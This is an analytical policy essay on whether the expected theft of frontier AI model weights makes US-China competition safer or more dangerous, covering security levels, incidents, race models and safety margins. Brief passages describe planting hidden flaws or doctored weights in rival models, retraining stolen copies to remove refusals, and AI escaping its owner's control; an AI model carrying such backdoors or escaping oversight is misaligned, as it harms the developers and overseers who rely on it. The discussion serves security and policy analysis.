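# Does the Expected Theft of AI Model Weights Stabilize or Destabilize Great-Power Competition?

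## Model weights, theft and the two kinds of stability

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights in a long series of steps to predict what text should come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight to make the predictions slightly better. By the end, the weights contain nearly everything the model can do. They are stored in a file, so anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model.

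The United States and China both treat AI as a matter of national power, and American companies own the strongest models. Many people who work on American security suspect that Chinese intelligence services want those models' weights, and some think the services already have them. Weight theft here means that a rival state, or someone acting for it, copies a developer's weights without permission. If both governments expect weight theft, does that expectation make war and reckless racing more or less likely?

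### What a thief gets and what is still missing

To make a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its time), a developer needs data, an enormous amount of computing and the methods that make training work. The weights are the product of all that spending. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of this. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, and the study estimates that it costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are long out of date, but weights are still worth stealing because using a copy costs far less than making the model.

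By this account, the thief needs only two things besides the weights, chips to run the model and its architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and leak, and a thief can perhaps work it out from the weights anyway. The developer also cannot monitor what the thief does with the copy, and further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

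*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay that Banerjee admits was written in haste, gives useful reasons to doubt how much a thief would gain. It argues that a state short of chips could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer would serve customers more cheaply. Profit matters little to a great power, but a chip shortage would still limit how many copies of the model it could run at once. Banerjee also doubts that weights teach a thief much about how to build the next model. They reveal the architecture but little else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, which the thief could then ask the model about.

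RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how that a thief who has only the weights lacks. These insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, and they are scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. A brief conversation is enough to pass some of them on, so they are in some ways easier to steal than the weights. Banerjee suspects that a spy service able to take the weights has probably taken many of the insights too.

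Unless the thief also has the secrets and engineers who can use them, the stolen copy will not improve while the developer keeps improving its own model. How much this matters depends on absorption time, the delay between stealing a model and putting it to effective use. If the thief needs six months and the developer replaces its best model every four, the thief will always be running an old model, though it may still be better than anything the thief could have built.

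Much of this reasoning fails for a model that speeds up AI research itself and that its developer has kept for internal use. Banerjee sees little value in stealing a model when free alternatives trail it by only a couple of months, but much more in stealing one of this kind. The essay's example is a model that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own laboratories and perhaps overtake the leader. The know-how that did not come with the weights would then matter less, because the stolen model could help to rediscover it.

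### Theft, expected theft and secret theft

Arguments about weight theft often confuse actual theft with beliefs about theft. Suppose an American developer has a nine-month lead, meaning that the best American AI is nine months ahead of the rival power's best.

If Chinese agents copy the model and have it running a month later, the actual American lead has shrunk, whatever either government believes.

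Now suppose that no theft has happened but both governments are sure that one will. This is expected theft, the belief by one or both powers that a rival will probably obtain frontier weights. The lead is still nine months, but behaviour may change. Washington may hurry, or put soldiers around the data centres, because it thinks the lead will not last. Beijing may see less reason to sabotage an American project whose results it counts on getting.

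The agents might instead copy the model without anyone in America noticing. An undetected theft can neither reassure nor alarm the victim, but it leaves the two governments with different estimates of the gap. Chinese planners would know that it is about a month, while American planners would still believe it is nine months.

A state that stole model weights would have good reasons to keep the theft secret. Banerjee points out that exposure would harm the state diplomatically and lead the developer to tighten security, which might permanently prevent further thefts by the same route. The state also could not safely offer the model to the public, because a developer can train a model to give a peculiar response to a secret passphrase and then test a suspicious rival product by typing the passphrase in.

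A proven theft would show that weights can be stolen, but not how governments behave when they expect theft. That expectation can shape policy for years even if it is wrong.

### Two kinds of stability

Strategists who studied nuclear weapons during the Cold War found that "stability" covered two different conditions, and the vocabulary has carried over to AI.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. The standard example is missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find, which would survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. Bombers parked in the open on a few airfields have the opposite effect. An enemy can destroy them by striking first, so their owner also has a reason to strike early, since it might lose them by waiting.

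Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by rushing to build more or faster in peacetime. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 aimed at this by limiting missile defences, which removed one reason for the United States and the Soviet Union to keep adding missiles to overwhelm them.

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now because the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack, but Israel feared the reactor would eventually give it one. A preemptive attack, by contrast, is a first strike by a state that believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Mutual assured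 AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance, relies on the threat of preventive attack.

A single theft can improve one kind of stability and worsen the other, so any claim that theft is "stabilizing" should specify which kind it means. Suppose a theft cuts a lead from a year to a month. In a confrontation, the two sides would have similar tools and neither would be far ahead, so the pressure to strike first against the other's AI programme may ease. In peacetime, though, one good training run is enough to overturn a one-month lead. Both sides therefore have more reason to hurry, and testing is an obvious place to save time. Strong security could do the reverse, giving the leader time to be careful but leaving the laggard less and less time to act.

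### How well the laboratories guard their weights

Whether it is reasonable to expect theft depends partly on how secure the weights are. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might reach a model's weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels according to the size of the attacking operation a system should be able to withstand.

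| Security level | What the system should stop | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
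| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for great-power competition. By the study's estimate, the most capable states can mount more than a hundred level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. States also have capabilities that criminals lack. The experts gave most attackers a chance of 20% or less of getting their own candidate hired by an ordinary technology company with basic security, but gave a top-priority state operation a chance above 80%.

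Even level 5, the highest level, requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 the study concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now provides a first draft of requirements, but people disagree about whether developers should aim for level 5 at all.

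The leading companies are some way below it. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member who has since examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3, which is well short of what would stop China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

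The exact rating is uncertain, but its direction is hard to dispute because Anthropic has conceded the main point. Its *Risk Report* (2026), as Faisal quotes it, puts both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. The report adds that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them.

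Another reason to doubt these ratings is that the scale measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and AI changes what a given number of people can do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals has collapsed. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI. Entering a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights, but a defence built in 2024 to stop ten professionals may now have to stop ten who can do the work of many more.

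### What is publicly known of attempts

As of early December 2026, no government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. There is suspicion, some of it well informed, and there have been a number of related incidents.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American laboratories. The article relies on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, written with unusual access to insiders, which concluded that Chinese espionage probably already reaches critical secrets, including weights and architectures. That conclusion is a judgment of likelihood, and neither text identifies a stolen model. Arnold's concrete example is the indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal proprietary AI technology from Google. Proprietary AI technology is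 a broader category than weights, and the indictment of one person does not establish that a state has a frontier model.

Nevo and colleagues count at least one past leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time, from the American company Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nobody has shown that a state was behind either. Other incidents involve misuse of a model without theft of its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

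The lack of a confirmed case offers little comfort, because skilled, patient intruders usually go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts who spoke to Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. From outside, a successful theft would look much the same as no theft. The question therefore remains open, but this doesn't support the claim that China already has the weights.

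The best-documented Chinese effort to acquire American AI capability is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another rather than stealing its weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that, since at least late 2024, these companies have drawn billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests, partly through a grey market of proxies that hide customers' locations. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker charge than ordering it.

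Distillation is better treated separately from weight theft when assessing stability, although people sometimes call it theft. Nevo and colleagues include it among their 38 routes because they count mimicry of a model as a threat to its weights. A distiller never touches the weights. It collects answers from a model that is open to customers, then pays for its own training run, with its own chips and engineers, to make an imitation that may fall short of the original. A weight thief gets the original and can also take a model that the developer has shown to nobody, which is where Banerjee locates most of the value. The developer may never see a trace of weight theft, whereas distillation leaves a great many requests in its logs. Better security for the weights does not stop distillation. If distillation is already narrowing the American lead, only the additional narrowing should be attributed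 to theft.

There are three views on how the expectation of theft affects great-power competition. The first is that it makes competition safer by keeping any lead too small to be worth a preventive attack. The second is that it makes competition more dangerous because it spreads fear, reduces the time leaders can spend on safety and pushes governments to militarize AI development. The third is that it changes little, because chips, know-how and other ways of catching up matter more than stolen weights.

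## The case that expected theft stabilizes by capping leads

The argument that expected theft makes competition safer starts from the premise that a country can use AI to dominate its rivals only if it is far ahead of them. A rival that can steal the best models never falls far behind, so it doesn't need to attack the leader to escape domination. The leader also has less to gain from rushing, because it cannot keep its lead. The writers who support individual steps of this argument mostly do so in passing, while arguing for something else, and nearly all of them hedge.

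### How far ahead a country must be

Many people who want the United States to race to build advanced AI assume that some level of AI will give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt this assumption. They number AI systems by capability and ask whether a country at one level could dominate a country one level below. They find it plausible that the advantage depends on the size of the gap, so a country with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15, while a country just behind the leader could resist domination.

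Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* takes the same view of superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. If America reached ASI a week before China, it would not automatically become supreme. China is unlikely to lose its standing as long as its own AI stays nearly as good.

Nuclear weapons increase the lead needed for dominance even further, since a country that wants to dominate China must first neutralize China's warheads. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks AGI is unlikely to make anyone confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear state in a first strike. The defender can use decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right,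 dominance does require an enormous lead, but theft also matters less to stability, because even a long American lead would not leave China defenceless.

A tiny lead could instead be decisive, a possibility that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. The AI race would then have a finish line, the first system able to improve itself. Each generation would build a better one, and whoever got there first would pull ahead permanently. Toner doesn't think it is at all clear that AI will develop this way. If it does, a rival that is a few months behind when the leader reaches that point can recover only if it can still steal the leader's weights afterward.

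### A ceiling on the lag

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that theft makes a huge lead unlikely. Since developers cannot yet keep out a determined state, a competitor can catch up by stealing the weights if it has the skill to use and improve them.

Suppose Chinese agents steal the best American model every six months and need three months to put each copy to use. They copy a model on 1 January and have it running on 1 April, by which time the Americans have made three more months of progress. They steal again on 1 July, but that copy is not ready until 1 October. Just before then, they are still using the January model, which is nine months old. The Chinese lag therefore ranges from the three-month absorption time to a ceiling of nine months, which is the absorption time plus the six-month interval between thefts.

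This assumes that China makes no progress of its own, always steals the best model and never fails. If the July theft fails and the next one succeeds on schedule, China has to rely on the January model until the following April, and the lag grows to 15 months.

At an ordinary pace of research, the cap might hardly matter. In the 2025 interview, Toner roughly estimated that China trailed by six to 12 months, with no confirmed theft of a frontier model. A nine-month cap becomes important only if the lead would otherwise grow much longer, and the most likely reason for that is AI taking over AI research.

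Suppose American AI research becomes ten times faster. The lag still never exceeds nine months, but in nine months the Americans now make as much progress as they used to make in 7.5 years. Roughly that much time separates the models of late 2026 from GPT-2, an OpenAI model of early 2019 whose stories often became incoherent. Even if agents copied the newest model every day, they would still trail by the three months they need to absorb it, which amounts to 2.5 years of progress at the old pace. To keep the gap down to nine months of progress at the old pace, the absorption time and the interval between thefts would have to add up to about 27 days.

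The stolen models would also speed up Chinese research, though a shortage of chips would limit by how much. If each copy let China work at five times the old pace from the day it came into use, the gap would peak at five years of progress instead of 7.5. Theft could therefore cap China's lag in time and still leave a large gap in capability, which is what would let one country dominate another.

The argument is therefore weaker if AI improves slowly or extremely fast. When progress is slow, theft easily keeps a rival close, but the rival may not need it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the gains from slow progress would probably spread across borders anyway, so the leader would be unlikely to pull far enough ahead to dominate. When progress is extremely fast, the rival badly needs stolen models, but they become obsolete within weeks. Theft helps the rival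 most at speeds in between, when the leader would otherwise pull away over a year or two and a stolen model is still useful by the time the rival gets it running.

### Stealing instead of attacking

Katzke and Futerman give the clearest reason to see espionage as a substitute for force. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. An American project to build it would then threaten China's nuclear deterrent, and with it China's security. China might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting, especially if it could hope to contain the war by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. But it could also try to keep up by stealing the project's research and models.

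Washington therefore faces a dilemma: China may keep pace if its espionage works, and may use force if it fails. Katzke and Futerman use this dilemma to argue against racing, because neither outcome gives the United States the safe supremacy it was racing for. Someone who thinks theft is stabilizing can accept the dilemma and add that having model weights stolen is much better than being attacked militarily.

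Stronger security could make an attack more tempting to China both by taking away the alternative of theft and by making the project easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman expect extreme precautions to require concentrating the project in fewer places, which would leave it more vulnerable to a single strike.

A fast follower has a further reason for restraint. Karl Mueller's chapter on averting attacks on AI development, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, while prioritizing espionage and expecting to put the technology to better use. An attack on American AI development could then look counterproductive, since it would damage the research that Chinese spies were drawing on. Mueller evidently does not count on Chinese patience, since he spends most of the chapter on how to deter an attack.

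Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes closest to stating the complete argument. He asks whether China would sabotage American AI, as the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction predicts. One reason to doubt it is that China may be confident that it can catch up quickly. If progress is fairly slow, or if China can still steal weights "deep into the intelligence explosion" (the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI), the United States may never gain a large lead, so China may not need sabotage. This argument covers the period when a cap on the lead would matter most, but only if theft still works then.

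Delaney does not put much weight on this point. It appears in a list of considerations, not all of which he endorses, alongside China's fear of escalation and the lack of any clear line at which to strike. He also raises the objection that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models. After weighing these considerations, he still gives about a 60% chance that China would use sabotage or attack to delay American AI by at least six months, assuming China expected American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power. That estimate should be far lower if he thought theft could reliably replace force.

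The idea was still circulating in late 2026, though again as an aside. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report a view that espionage could make any advantage "ephemeral". They cite the earlier paper by two of them and an interview that Toner gave to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in August 2026. They also warn that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

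Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for restraint unrelated to theft. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither power would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Mueller adds that Beijing may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. So if China never attacks American data centres, it will be hard to tell whether expected theft was a reason.

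### Less to gain from racing

The argument also applies to the leader. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin asked Toner whether America was on track to stop China from taking its best models at the last minute, and she said no. Wiblin suggested this undermined the case for hurrying to train the best model in America, since China would have it soon afterwards.

Toner partly agreed. If the contest is only about who has the most advanced model, the likelihood of theft reduces the benefit of developing that model first. But she declined to call this a "knockdown argument", because a country with more computing power could use the same model more widely and build its successor sooner. She advised that anyone who says America must take risks to be first should weigh those risks against the chance that someone steals the result.

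Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with a series of simple games. In each game, two countries choose whether to race or hold back, and numbers represent how good each outcome is for them. The first game represents the view of people who favour racing, and each later game changes one outcome.

| Outcome | Opening version | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner can dominate | After counting the gains from cooperation |
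|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back: each gets | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| One races alone: the racer gets | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| One races alone: the other gets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race: each gets | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The opening version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, scoring 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. Counting the dangers of a race lowers the score when both race from 2 to 1, but they still race because 1 is better than 0.

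Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent theft by reducing the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is indeed no longer strictly dominant, since a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way. But racing still never yields less than holding back, and it yields more if the rival races. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. Racing then yields 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, while holding back yields 3 − 3*p*. The difference is *p*, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

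A bigger cut to the prize would strengthen the case for holding back. If racing alone were worth only 2, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was less than 50% likely to race. These thresholds are only illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. They also call their reduction modest, and theft accounts for only part of it. The prize also shrinks because rivals might sabotage the leader, and because a rapidly improving AI might escape its owner's control, leaving no country dominant.

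In the final version of the model, cooperation makes restraint clearly attractive by raising its value when both sides hold back. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, holding back is better as long as the rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. Theft helps by shrinking the prize, but on this account it cannot replace cooperation.

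The games arguably understate the effect of theft in one respect. In every version, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, as though it were at the rival's mercy, but it should get more if it can steal what the rival builds. Suppose China's payoff in this position rises to 2 in the third version. China then does better by holding back and stealing, which yields 2, than by joining the race, which yields 1. This is the fast-follower strategy that Mueller describes. If China holds back, America gets 3 whether or not it races, so it gains nothing by racing alone. This result depends entirely on China's confidence that it can keep stealing.

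### If the theft stops working

That confidence may be misplaced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of their reasons for doubting a large lead is conclusive, and they allow that developers might use AI to secure their systems. A large project could use many AIs to find and fix flaws in its software. Whether this would stop theft by a determined state depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which nobody yet knows.

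The AI most worth stealing is the kind that can do research by itself, and its developer could also use it to improve security. A country that had stolen every earlier model might therefore fail to steal this one, which is a particular problem for the argument that theft stabilizes competition by capping leads.

In the earlier example, suppose the last successful theft takes place in January and American research is running ten times faster than before. By the following January, China's newest copy would be behind by what used to be ten years of progress. China would also be in a worse position than if it had never relied on theft, because a country that expects to copy has less reason to maintain a strong programme of its own. Katzke and Futerman's dilemma would then return in its dangerous form, in which espionage no longer works and force is the remaining option.

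China might also lack access because it had not started trying early enough. Toner thought in 2025 that the best hope of avoiding theft was that China might not bother, because freely available models seemed nearly as good as the secret ones. Spying on a well-guarded laboratory takes long preparation, so if the gap then widened quickly, Chinese leaders might want stolen weights at once and find that their agents had no way in. Chinese services are suspected of already targeting American laboratories, which makes this less likely, but a service that targets a laboratory may still be unable to take its best model on demand.

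### Whether the rival trusts its access

Reliable access to a rival's models will not reassure a government that doubts it has that access. Mueller argues that the actual state of AI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe and expect. For expected theft to prevent an attack, Chinese leaders would have to believe that their agents can steal the best American model, that the copy will work, and that the next theft will succeed too.

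They would have good reasons to wonder, since the developer might be keeping a stronger model elsewhere, and stealing one model reveals little about the others. The stolen copy might also have been tampered with. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own systems in military use. The United States could likewise hint that some of the weights within reach of Chinese spies were doctored, which might be enough to make China distrust all of them.

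China also cannot easily test its access in advance, because a theft that is discovered might be the last. A cautious intelligence service would therefore steal rarely, which protects its access but lengthens the lag. Frequent theft would keep the lag short and show leaders that the access still worked, but it would increase the risk of losing that access.

Katzke and Futerman argue that China might feel secure and refrain from attacking if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race, but that this would require the race to be dangerously close. America would then have none of the spare time that people who favour racing hope to spend on safety.

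## The case that expected theft destabilizes by thinning safety margins and spurring militarization

The opposing case also starts from the spare time that a lead provides. A developer that is far ahead can use part of its lead, its safety margin, to test a model, delay a release or hold back a capability it does not understand, and still finish first. A developer that thinks a rival may copy its best model next month cannot count on any margin, so it has a reason to hurry now even if the theft never happens. On this view, governments will also take control of the laboratories, rush AI into military use and strike back at the suspected thief.

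### A lead as time for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its current form in *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. He suggests spending an extra six months on alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) during an intelligence explosion. The leader could also use the time to build defences against new weapons the AI had made possible.

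Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing a model that can do AI research by itself, just as the intelligence explosion begins. China could then start its own explosion even if it had been far behind. He expects Chinese leaders to skip precautions because a lead of even a few months might decide the military balance, and the Americans to do the same to avoid domination. Even if the United States still finished first, it would have taken enormous risks. Aschenbrenner considers parity at this point the most dangerous position, yet it is what people who think theft is stabilizing want.

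Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI reached a similar view after interviewing more than 100 specialists. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". The Harrises therefore want America to secure its research before speeding it up, since faster progress in an insecure laboratory helps China at least as much as it helps America. They want a long lead partly because controlling superintelligence looks so hard. The alignment researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of it between 10% and 80%.

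Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more recent version of this argument. It calls for an American lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, since the remedies it proposes, tighter chip controls and action against distillation, would also hurt its Chinese competitors. The paper does not discuss stolen weights, though its reasoning about close races would apply to them.

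There is little evidence on how much caution a given lead allows. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The American government's behaviour in mid-2026 suggests otherwise. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that former White House AI czar David Sacks put the lead over China at six to nine months that June, yet the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's strongest models because of safety and national security concerns. A lead of that size evidently leaves some room for caution, but it is several times longer than the one or two months that Aschenbrenner fears.

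### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

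A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level is

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

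Suppose the leader's capability is 1.4, the runner-up's is 1.0 and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and scores 0.6, with a 20% chance of disaster. To beat that score, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, which would make winning worth less than 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the runner-up has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would have a reason to try to win. At 0.9, for example, the leader would score only 0.5, and the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better for it than the 0.45 it would get by losing.

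If a theft raises the runner-up's capability to 1.2, halving the lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Enmity matters as much as the lead. If the theft also increases enmity, the danger rises further, while halving enmity would fully offset the lost lead. A leader that starts with a very large lead can lose some of it without reducing safety. With enmity at 0.5, a theft that cut the lead from 1.0 to 0.5 would do no harm, because the leader could still maintain complete safety.

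The model also partly supports Aschenbrenner's warning that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal models too. With more teams, the average gap between the two most capable teams is smaller. If enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include theft in the model, but it is easy to add. Suppose the leader must fix its safety level before it knows whether a theft will halve its lead from 0.4 to 0.2. If the leader keeps its safety level at 0.8 and the theft happens, the rival can win with a level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster is about 40%. If the leader cuts its level to 0.4 in advance, it wins whether or not the theft happens, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

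With these numbers, the leader benefits from cutting safety in advance only if it thinks theft is more than 80% likely. At the maximum enmity of 1, the threshold drops to 50%. In this example, a leader that is nearly certain of theft would cut its precautions, which would do more damage than a theft that takes it by surprise. The damage would be the same even if the expected theft never came.

The results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score wins, however small the difference. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, allowed for luck and found that races are generally less dangerous when a small advantage matters less. A thin margin would then be most dangerous if the AI race had the sort of finish line Toner described. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage, in which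 losing a few months would presumably be less serious.

Emery and colleagues also modeled races in which the loser's AI could cause a disaster. The larger the loser's share of the risk, the more dangerous the race became, partly because losers tend to be laggards who cut more corners. That makes theft look worse, since a stolen model in careless hands could do harm even if the thief never caught up. But they also describe a race model by Stafford and others in which the opposite holds for bitter rivals, and a larger gap makes disaster more likely. If that model better describes the United States and China, a theft that narrowed the gap would make their race safer. The formula states the safety-margin argument precisely but doesn't show whether it is right.

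### Published research has a similar effect

Publishing research can narrow the gap between competing developers, much as theft does. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers a scenario in which everybody has the same algorithms or even source code. Developers would then differ mainly in computing power and data, and the last stages of the race would probably be closer.

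Bostrom thinks the leader in a close race could not pause without losing its lead. Some safety work may be possible only after the rest of a system is finished. If that work takes six months and the nearest competitor is three months behind, the leader must either skip it or let a possibly less careful developer go first. The leader would also struggle to accept safety measures that make its AI worse. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a large lead could tolerate that, even temporarily.

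Bostrom's argument about openness applies only partly to theft. He worries in part that openness creates many competitors, at least one of which will go ahead without safeguards. A spy service that steals a model for its own government adds or strengthens one competitor. But that competitor gets a finished model, while one that reads a published algorithm still has to pay for training. Weight theft may therefore help fewer rivals than openness does, but bring each of them closer to the leader.

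### From suspected theft to militarization

The argument about governments is that suspecting theft leads a government to take control of its laboratories, then to adopt AI for military use before testing it properly, and finally to retaliate against the suspected thief. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

Suspicion is well founded. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists several successful thefts. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips, in the first AI-related conviction under the federal economic espionage law. That April, Toner told the committee that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies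 training data to leading American developers. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model, but Harris and Harris report that laboratory insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. These accounts are anonymous, but they help explain why suspicion is so strong.

There is also some evidence that fear of leaks leads to state control. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made certain employees hand in their passports because they knew possible state secrets, and that the provincial Communist Party committee screened its prospective investors. American moves have gone less far. Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will tolerate weak security until superintelligence is close and then crack down suddenly. He cites an expert's estimate that only something like a government project could cut the chance that a top-priority Chinese theft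 attempt succeeds to below 10%. Arnold argues that a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary but wants government-audited data centres and security clearances for work on the riskiest models, and would treat those models as state secrets. Arnold mainly fears that theft could help China monopolize advanced AI, which is a different concern from lost time for safety.

Governments have reasons besides theft to intervene. Toner points out that technologies of comparable strategic importance have historically developed under the American government and firms close to it. Expected theft would probably bring state control sooner and make it stricter, but some control is likely anyway.

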